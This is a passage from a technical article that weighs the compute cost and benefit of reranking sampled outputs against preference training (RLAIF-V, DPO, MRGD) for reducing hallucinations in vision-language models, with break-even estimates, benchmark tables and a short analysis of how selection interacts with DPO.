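The small claim-splitting model took another 1.2 hours of data collection and 0.5 hours of fine-tuning on the same kind of machine, or 13.6 GPU-hours. Developers can reuse the claim-splitting model for other models.

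Data collection accounts for almost 90% of the 7B model's total compute. It consists largely of sampling responses and checking their claims, which direct reranking also does for every user. Each of the four rounds used 4,000 instructions. If the 48 hours cover all four rounds, each instruction took about 86 GPU-seconds.

MRGD's hallucination reward model took far less compute to train, at about nine minutes on eight H100 GPUs, or 1.2 GPU-hours. Mañas and colleagues used existing preference data, so this figure excludes label collection, and the closer comparison is with the 48 GPU-hours that RLAIF-V used for training alone. H100s are also faster than A100s, and the reward model saw its data only once, whereas RLAIF-V trained for four passes in each round.

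### An illustrative break-even point

The 432 GPU-hours for RLAIF-V's 7B model equal 1,555,200 GPU-seconds. Dividing this by the extra time per answer gives the number of answers at which reranking has cost as much as training:

| Selection method | Extra GPU time per answer | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| MRGD, 10 samples | 5.44 seconds | 286,000 answers |
| MRGD, 30 samples | 13.43 seconds | 116,000 answers |
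| Direct claim checking, at RLAIF-V's data-collection rate | about 86 seconds | 18,000 answers |

The MRGD rows combine timings from one study with training compute from another, and the two methods don't produce equally faithful captions. The calculation also ignores batching across users. A busy service would caption many photographs at once, lowering the GPU time per caption and raising the break-even points, perhaps by a large factor.

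The claim-checking row comes from one study and one type of GPU, and it assumes that a reranker would use as many candidates per prompt as the study did when collecting data. More candidates would lower the break-even point. A better-optimized labeller would raise it, but would also reduce the compute needed for RLAIF-V's data collection.

### When each approach is cheaper

A service that writes 10,000 captions a day would reach even the highest of these break-even points within a month, so training uses less compute for a popular product with a stable model. Reranking uses less for a researcher who wants to describe 5,000 photographs once. MRGD with 10 samples would add about 8 GPU-hours and direct claim checking about 120, compared with 432 for training.

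Reranking also has an advantage when a developer replaces the model often, because preference training has to be repeated for each new model. MRGD's reward models needed no retraining for the two newer models that Mañas and colleagues tested. A developer could reduce the compute needed for retraining by reusing old preference pairs. If only RLAIF-V's 48 GPU-hours of training remained, the break-even point with MRGD at 10 samples would fall from 286,000 to about 32,000 captions. But the old pairs would match the new model's mistakes less well, which can make training less effective.

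A company that offers its model only through a commercial interface may not let customers change the weights, which rules out preference training. Customers can still request several responses and have their own labeller check them.

Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on the cost of an error. At a hypothetical price of two dollars per GPU-hour, 86 GPU-seconds cost about five cents. If checking lowers the chance of a harmful error by five percentage points, it saves money whenever such an error would cost more than about a dollar.

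A larger model can be a better use of the money than either method. On RealWorldQA, which tests spatial understanding, Sammani and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B scored 69.54% with direct answers and 72.68% with majority voting. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 77.25% with direct answers, which took an average of 0.2 seconds across the benchmarks. The larger model needs more memory, but it was faster and more accurate than voting with the smaller one.

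### Sampling more only where the risk is high

A developer can save compute by reranking outputs only for prompts on which the model is likely to hallucinate. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G et al., 2026) predicts this before the model generates any text. After the model processes the image and the question, a small neural network takes one of the model's internal states as input and outputs a risk score. This takes 10 to 15 milliseconds, less than 1% of the time needed to generate a typical 100-token answer.

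The team tested the method on eight models with 10,000 questions from six benchmarks. GPT-4 judged which answers contained hallucinations, and it agreed with human consensus on 97% of a sample of 200. The team measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a question the model hallucinates on gets a higher risk score than one it answers without hallucinating, where guessing gives 0.5. When the risk score was computed from the state at the last token of the question, the AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.93 for seven models and 0.61 for FastVLM.

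The average AUROC was lower within single question categories, ranging from 0.71 for relations to 0.88 for objects. Part of the overall result may therefore come from recognizing which kinds of question are difficult.

Kogilathota and colleagues propose sending risky questions to a stronger model but did not test this. Their figures can be used to estimate how much sampling a similar rule could save in reranking. Gemma 3 12B hallucinated on about 11% of the questions. At the threshold with the best F1 score, the risk score flagged 71% of these, and 57% of the questions it flagged were ones where the model hallucinated. It would therefore flag about 13% of all questions. Sampling 16 candidates for flagged questions and one for the rest would average three per question instead of 16, but the 29% of hallucinations that the score missed would get no extra samples.

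Predicting hallucinations could save less compute on long descriptions. Two-thirds of the test questions had yes-no answers, and most models hallucinated on only a small share of them all. But more than half of LLaVA 1.5's descriptions on Object HalBench contained a hallucinated object, so even a perfect predictor would have to flag most prompts.

Extra candidates also add little if the model is almost always right or almost always wrong, so a high risk does not mean that more samples will help. If the model is right 30% of the time, eight independent candidates and a perfect scorer raise the chance of a faithful answer from 30% to about 94%. Jeddi and colleagues therefore give the most samples to questions of intermediate difficulty. Their predictor reads the image but not the question, and the method draws one, three, five or seven samples and takes a majority vote.

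One of their experiments isolates the effect of adapting the number of samples. In both versions, the software removed 75% of the image tokens, which is why five samples can cost less than one ordinary answer. Computation is relative to one answer with the full image:

| Benchmark | Always five samples: score | Computation | Adaptive number: score | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | 83.97 | 0.36 | 86.2 | 0.31 |
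| CV-Bench | 74.3 | 0.55 | 73.2 | 0.49 |
| POPE | 84.7 | 0.50 | 84.1 | 0.41 |
| MME | 2,373 | 0.58 | 2,280 | 0.41 |

Adapting the number of samples saved 11% to 29% of the computation on these four benchmarks, but scores fell on three of them. Removing image tokens saved more, although it can hide small details. With a single answer, removing them lowered accuracy on DocVQA, a benchmark of questions about documents, from 81.43% to 76.79%.

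### Stopping when a candidate is good enough

A reranker can also use the first scores to set how many more candidates to draw. *AdaBoN* (2025) does this to divide a fixed number of samples among several prompts. In its example with two prompts and 50 samples, giving each prompt 25 yields an expected total reward of 1.72, while a two-stage allocation based on the early results yields 1.87. The method suits jobs that process many images together. Jacobson and colleagues point out that for a single prompt it still uses all the samples and takes twice as long.

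The gains from adaptive stopping on text tasks vary. With equal budgets, the adaptive method in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) won about 50% of comparisons with ordinary best-of-N with few samples and just over 54% with more than 100. *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports better accuracy than several baselines with fewer than eight samples on average, but its method also combines the answers differently, so the accuracy gain doesn't come from adaptive sampling alone.

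Jacobson and colleagues allow at most two batches, to limit the user's wait. If the best response so far outranks a share $u$ of the model's possible responses, a second batch of $N$ raises that share on average by

$$\frac{N}{N+1} - u + \frac{u^{N+1}}{N+1}$$

For $N = 10$, the expected gain is 0.41 when $u = 0.5$, 0.04 when $u = 0.9$ and 0.0005 when $u = 0.99$. The method draws a second batch only if the gain outweighs the predicted computation and waiting time. It predicts how long the second batch will take from the time taken by the first, so it stops sooner when the server is slow.

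The team simulated this with scored responses from four text-only models. The method matched the quality of best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer generations. It could have saved 25% if it had known exactly how the best response ranked, and an ideal method that draws one response at a time could save almost 49%. Counting latency as a cost changed the savings considerably:

| How latency depends on batch size | Saving if one second costs as much as 10 generations | Saving if one second costs as much as 100 generations |
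|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Partly | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| In proportion | 14.0% | 28.2% |

When the server can run the whole batch in parallel, stopping early saves almost nothing, because a second batch makes the user wait again.

If the score counts rejected claims, the reranker can stop at the first candidate with none, because no later candidate can beat it. If the labeller has a 15% chance of rejecting each of 10 claims, about 20% of candidates will have no rejected claims. With a limit of 32 candidates, the reranker would then check about five on average, which takes about 51 claim checks instead of 320. For descriptions with 20 claims, the average rises to about 18 candidates.

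The first perfect candidate is as likely to be faithful as one chosen at random from all the perfect ones, so the reranker loses nothing by stopping at the first, unless it would have used coverage to break the tie. Drawing candidates one at a time is slow, but the reranker could draw them in batches of eight. With 10 claims per response, the first batch would contain a perfect candidate for 83% of prompts.

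## Whether reranking still helps after preference training

When Yu and colleagues reranked responses from RLAIF-V's models, which had already been trained on claim checks, most hallucination rates fell again, though by much less than they had fallen during training. It is harder to tell whether the two gains add up, because that depends on how much the same reranking would have helped before training.

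### A test with four results

One can test this by measuring the hallucination rates of the original model and the preference-trained model, each with a single response and with the best of $N$. The prompts, sampling settings, scorer and $N$ should be the same throughout. Each model's single-response rate should be the average over the candidates that the reranker chooses from, so that it differs from the best-of-$N$ rate only because of selection.

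Measuring reranking's effect in odds allows a comparison before and after training, whereas subtracting the same number of percentage points can give a negative rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50% of the original model's descriptions contain a hallucination, that reranking lowers this to 25%, and that training alone lowers it to 10%. Subtracting reranking's 25 points from the trained model's 10% would give −15%. In odds, reranking raises the original model's odds of a description without hallucinations from 1 to 3. For a pass-or-fail checker with fixed error rates, the largest factor by which reranking can multiply these odds doesn't depend on how good the model is. A reranker that works as well after training as before should therefore triple the trained model's odds, from 9 to 27.

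| Outcome | Trained model, best of N | Factor by which reranking multiplies the trained model's odds |
|---|---|---|
| Additive gains | 3.6% | 3 |
| Partly overlapping gains | for example 6% | 1.7 |
| Redundant gains | 10% | 1 |

A rate below 3.6% would mean training had made reranking more effective, and a rate above 10% would mean reranking had become harmful.

### Reranking RLAIF-V's trained models

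Yu and colleagues published three of these four results for each model. The result for the original model with reranking is missing because their test on the untrained LLaVA 1.5 used the 12-billion-parameter model's score. The table shows what self-feedback added to the trained models. RefoMB has a development split of 99 instructions and a test split of 261.

| Measure | 7B: one response → best of 32 | 12B: one response → best of 16 |
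|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench: descriptions with a hallucinated object | 10.5% → 6.8% | 4.5% → 4.5% |
| Object HalBench: mentioned objects that are false | 5.2% → 3.8% | 2.9% → 2.6% |
| MHumanEval: responses with a hallucination | 44.5% → 39.7% | 35.6% → 29.5% |
| MMHal-Bench: responses with a hallucination | 32.3% → 28.1% | 32.3% → 26.0% |
| MMHal-Bench: quality score | 2.95 → 3.07 | 3.15 → 3.44 |
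| RefoMB development: trustworthiness wins | 47.2% → 55.7% | 58.1% → 62.9% |
| RefoMB development: overall wins | 22.5% → 24.4% | 28.3% → 30.3% |
| RefoMB test: trustworthiness wins | 44.4% → 48.7% | 54.8% → 56.9% |
| RefoMB test: overall wins | 18.2% → 18.8% | 25.9% → 25.2% |

Reranking improved the result in 16 of the 18 comparisons, left it unchanged in one and made it slightly worse in one. On Object HalBench, reranking multiplied the 7B model's odds of producing a description without hallucinated objects by 1.6, while training multiplied them by about ten. On MHumanEval, reranking multiplied the odds by 1.2 for the 7B model and 1.3 for the 12B model.

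Reranking takes a lot of computation for what it achieves. For every 1,000 descriptions it returns, the 7B model generates 31,000 extra ones, and 37 fewer of the returned descriptions contain a hallucinated object. It therefore takes about 840 extra descriptions to reduce that number by one.

### How many responses changed

The percentages are less reliable than they look because they are based on small numbers of responses. On MHumanEval, reranking reduced the number of responses with a hallucination from 65 to 58 out of 146 for the 7B model and from 52 to 43 for the 12B model. On MMHal-Bench, the number fell from 31 to 27 out of 96 for the 7B model and from 31 to 25 for the 12B model.

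If the two sets of responses were independent, the 7B model's 4.8-point gain on MHumanEval would have a standard error of about 5.8 points, and the 12B model's 6.1-point gain would be only slightly larger than its standard error. But both sets answer the same questions, which usually makes the comparison more precise. How much more precise depends on how many answers reranking corrected and how many it spoiled, and Yu and colleagues give only the totals. If it corrected seven answers and spoiled none, a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. If it corrected 12 and spoiled five, the probability would be 14%.

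The agreement between benchmarks is better evidence than any single row, but the rows are not independent. MHumanEval includes all 96 MMHal-Bench questions, so the improvements on these two benchmarks are partly measured on the same questions. RefoMB's two win rates also come from the same responses.

The main results use RefoMB's development split, where trustworthiness gains were about twice as large as on the larger test split. Across all 360 instructions, trustworthiness rose by 5.5 points for the 7B model and 2.8 for the 12B model. The overall win rate, which also counts helpfulness, rose by 1.0 point for the 7B model and did not rise for the 12B model. Reranking seems to have made the responses somewhat more faithful but not noticeably more useful.

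Results for single categories vary even more. On questions about relations, the 7B model's trustworthiness rate rose from 42.0% to 63.4% on the development split, which has only 14 such questions, but fell from 39.5% to 38.2% on the test split, which has 38.

A larger benchmark would settle whether these gains are real. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 10.5% to 6.8% at the 5% significance level requires roughly 900 descriptions per method if the two sets are independent. AMBER's generative part has 1,004 images and would also show whether reranking had lowered coverage.

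The decoding settings may not match either. Yu and colleagues specify nucleus sampling for the self-feedback candidates but give no setting for the single responses. If the single responses came from greedy decoding, the table may understate the effect of selection, as Gunjal and colleagues' comparison may also do. Selection could then have helped the 12B model somewhat, even though its Object HalBench result stayed at 4.5%. A greedy baseline would still be the right comparison for a developer deciding whether to replace greedy decoding with reranking.

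### A different scorer on a DPO-trained model

In RLAIF-V, the reranking score comes from the same feedback used in training. Mañas and colleagues tested a separate signal by applying MRGD, their sentence-by-sentence search, to the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision, which had already been trained with DPO. Llama's preference data included examples of visual grounding, but MRGD's reward model was trained on other datasets.

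| Llama 3.2 Vision | COCO: descriptions with a hallucination | COCO: coverage | AMBER: descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 20.52% | 71.45% | 35.4% | 66.0% |
| MRGD, hallucination score only | 15.50% | 69.54% | 25.2% | 65.0% |
| MRGD, equal weights | 16.75% | 71.47% | 28.8% | 68.9% |
| MRGD, coverage score only | 24.50% | 74.13% | 42.2% | 70.7% |

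Reranking with the hallucination score alone reduced the number of descriptions containing a hallucination by about 100 out of roughly 1,000 on AMBER and about 250 out of 5,000 on COCO. These differences are at least five standard errors, so chance is a much less likely explanation than it is for the results on RLAIF-V's small benchmarks. Coverage fell by one point on AMBER and two on COCO. With equal weights, hallucination still fell on both benchmarks, while coverage held steady on COCO and rose by nearly three points on AMBER.

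Prompting for better descriptions worked less well. When Mañas and colleagues put the desired properties into the prompt and decoded greedily, the captions became about 75% longer, and the share containing a hallucination rose to 25.24% on COCO and 39.4% on AMBER.

MRGD helped Llama 3.2 Vision less than it helped LLaVA 1.5. With the hallucination score alone, it multiplied Llama's odds of producing a description without hallucinations by 1.4 on COCO and 1.6 on AMBER, compared with 4.3 and 2.5 for LLaVA 1.5. Mañas and colleagues expected this because Llama starts out with fewer object errors on COCO. But they sampled from Llama at a temperature of 0.2 and from LLaVA 1.5 at 1.0, and a low temperature makes candidates more alike. For SmolVLM-2, which they also sampled at 0.2, the factors were 1.5 and 1.6, close to Llama's. They also asked Llama for "a few sentences" instead of a detailed description,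 so a sentence-level search has fewer choices to make.

The experiment shows that a model with preference training can still gain from a scorer trained on other data. It can't show how much of MRGD's benefit DPO had already provided, because it has no results for Llama 3.2 Vision before DPO.

After training has reduced a model's false statements, a developer could also use reranking to recover missing details. Llama's greedy captions scored about ten points lower than LLaVA 1.5's on coverage of COCO objects. Mañas and colleagues suggest that preference and safety training may have made Llama more cautious, though the request for shorter captions could also have lowered its coverage.

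### A four-way test in image generation

*Can We Generate Images with CoT?* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports all four results for the reverse task, generating an image from a text prompt. It uses the Show-o model and the GenEval benchmark, which tests whether an image has the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

Their scorer, or verifier, is LLaVA-OneVision, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. It takes the prompt and a finished image and outputs "yes" or "no" for whether they match. The team selects the image with the highest probability of "yes". They fine-tuned the verifier on 288,000 labelled examples, then used the same data to build 10,000 preference pairs for DPO. A second round of DPO used about 7,000 new pairs from the updated model. Training and selection therefore drew on largely the same feedback, as in RLAIF-V.

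The team also tested LLaVA-OneVision without fine-tuning and a third verifier, PARM, which drops unpromising images partway through generation and then chooses among the rest. The table gives GenEval scores, with 20 candidates wherever a verifier chose the image:

| Verifier | Before DPO | After two rounds of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, not fine-tuned | 0.61 | 0.70 |
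| LLaVA-OneVision, fine-tuned | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| PARM | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Reranking with the fine-tuned verifier added 0.10 before DPO and 0.07 after it, so the gains from reranking and DPO partly overlapped. The other two verifiers kept nearly two-thirds of their benefit. The fine-tuned verifier, which was trained on the same labels as DPO, kept at least as large a share of its benefit as the verifier not trained on them. This is weak evidence because the scores are rounded to two decimals, but it gives no sign that sharing labels made reranking redundant.

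How much the gains overlapped depended on the task:

| GenEval category | Original model | With fine-tuned verifier | After DPO | After DPO, with fine-tuned verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Counting | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Position | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Attribute binding | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

(Attribute binding means giving each object its own colour.) For counting, DPO and the verifier together did slightly worse than the verifier alone. For position, the verifier added 14 points before DPO and 19 after it, but this doesn't show that training made selection more effective, because the verifier multiplied the odds of success by 2.7 before DPO and by 2.2 after. When a model almost never gets something right, even a large improvement in its odds adds only a few points.

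Guo and colleagues also used the verifier's scores in the DPO training itself, and reranking with the same verifier still improved the results. Training alone gave a score of 0.67, and choosing among 20 candidates raised it to 0.75. (A second table in the paper lists 0.72 for training alone, but that row repeats the figures for another method.) With PARM, the score rose from 0.69 to 0.77.

These verifiers may suit their task better than most claim checkers suit theirs. The team built the verifiers' training prompts from GenEval's six templates, though it removed prompts that overlapped with the test. GenEval's prompts also name only a few objects, whereas a long description of a photograph can contain dozens of claims.

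### Why reranking may gain less after training

A reranker has fewer errors to remove after successful training. How much this matters depends on how the scores vary between responses. Suppose that the number of rejected claims in a response follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, with mean $\lambda$. If training reaches the exact solution of the reward-maximization problem behind DPO, it multiplies the probability of a response with $n$ rejected claims by a factor proportional to $e^{-n/\beta}$:

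$$\frac{\lambda^n}{n!}\, e^{-n/\beta} = \frac{(\lambda e^{-1/\beta})^n}{n!}$$

This is again a Poisson distribution, apart from a constant, with the smaller mean $\lambda e^{-1/\beta}$. If training lowers the mean from 2 to 0.5, choosing the best of eight independent candidates removes 1.67 rejected claims on average before training and 0.50 after it. The reduction is smaller after training because the model averages only 0.5 rejected claims before reranking. Many of its candidates will also tie, since on average about five of the eight have no rejected claims and so can't be ranked by the count.

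The gain from reranking need not shrink if the score has no upper limit. If rewards are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the same kind of training gives a normal distribution with mean $\mu + s^2/\beta$ and the same standard deviation, so reranking adds the same amount to the average score as before training. This result applies only to the score, and the scorer may be less accurate on the unusual responses that now score highest.

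Training can also make the samples for a given photograph more alike. If the remaining hallucinations are mostly on a few hard photographs, extra samples will rarely help. The overall hallucination rate doesn't show whether this is happening, but one could sample each prompt several times and count how often the verdicts differ between samples.

A labeller reused for reranking also still misses the kinds of errors it missed during training. Suppose it detects half of the original model's errors, and training removes 80% of those but none of the others. Out of every 100 original errors, 60 remain, and the labeller can detect only 10 of them. Reranking with the same labeller could have removed at most half of the errors before training, but it can remove at most a sixth of those that remain. A labeller with different weaknesses could remove more, which is a reason to rerank with a scorer that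 wasn't used in training.

Yu and colleagues found a similar benefit from varied training data. Adding pairs from RLHF-V's human corrections, or from a dataset other researchers built with heuristic rules, made the model more trustworthy than training on RLAIF-V's pairs alone.

### Why some of the gain may remain

Reranking would still be useful even after perfect training, because DPO keeps the trained model close to the reference model, which means it still produces better and worse responses. Actual training also stops short of the best possible model. Yu and colleagues found that the improvement from DPO soon levelled off when they collected pairs only once, but object hallucination kept falling when they collected new pairs after each round. A reranker might therefore have more errors to correct in a model trained for only one round.

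Direct claim checking can also catch errors that training has left, because the labeller examines the new photograph itself.

The self-feedback score includes no such check, so selecting by it pushes the output further in the direction of training. One can see this by imagining a softer kind of selection that multiplies each response's probability by its probability ratio raised to a power $a$:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \left( \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right)^{a} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(1+a)\, r(x,y)/\beta}$$

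The right-hand side is the solution to the original training problem with $\beta$ replaced by $\beta/(1+a)$. With $a = 1$, this kind of selection has the same effect as exact training with $\beta$ halved. Best-of-N selection with a length-normalized score also favours the responses that training has already made more likely, though it is not identical.

More training or a smaller $\beta$ might therefore provide some of RLAIF-V's gain from reranking, without extra samples for each answer. One could check this by adding a fifth result to the test, a single response from a model trained with a smaller $\beta$. If it matched the reranked model on both hallucination and coverage, self-feedback would only be making up for training that had stopped too early.
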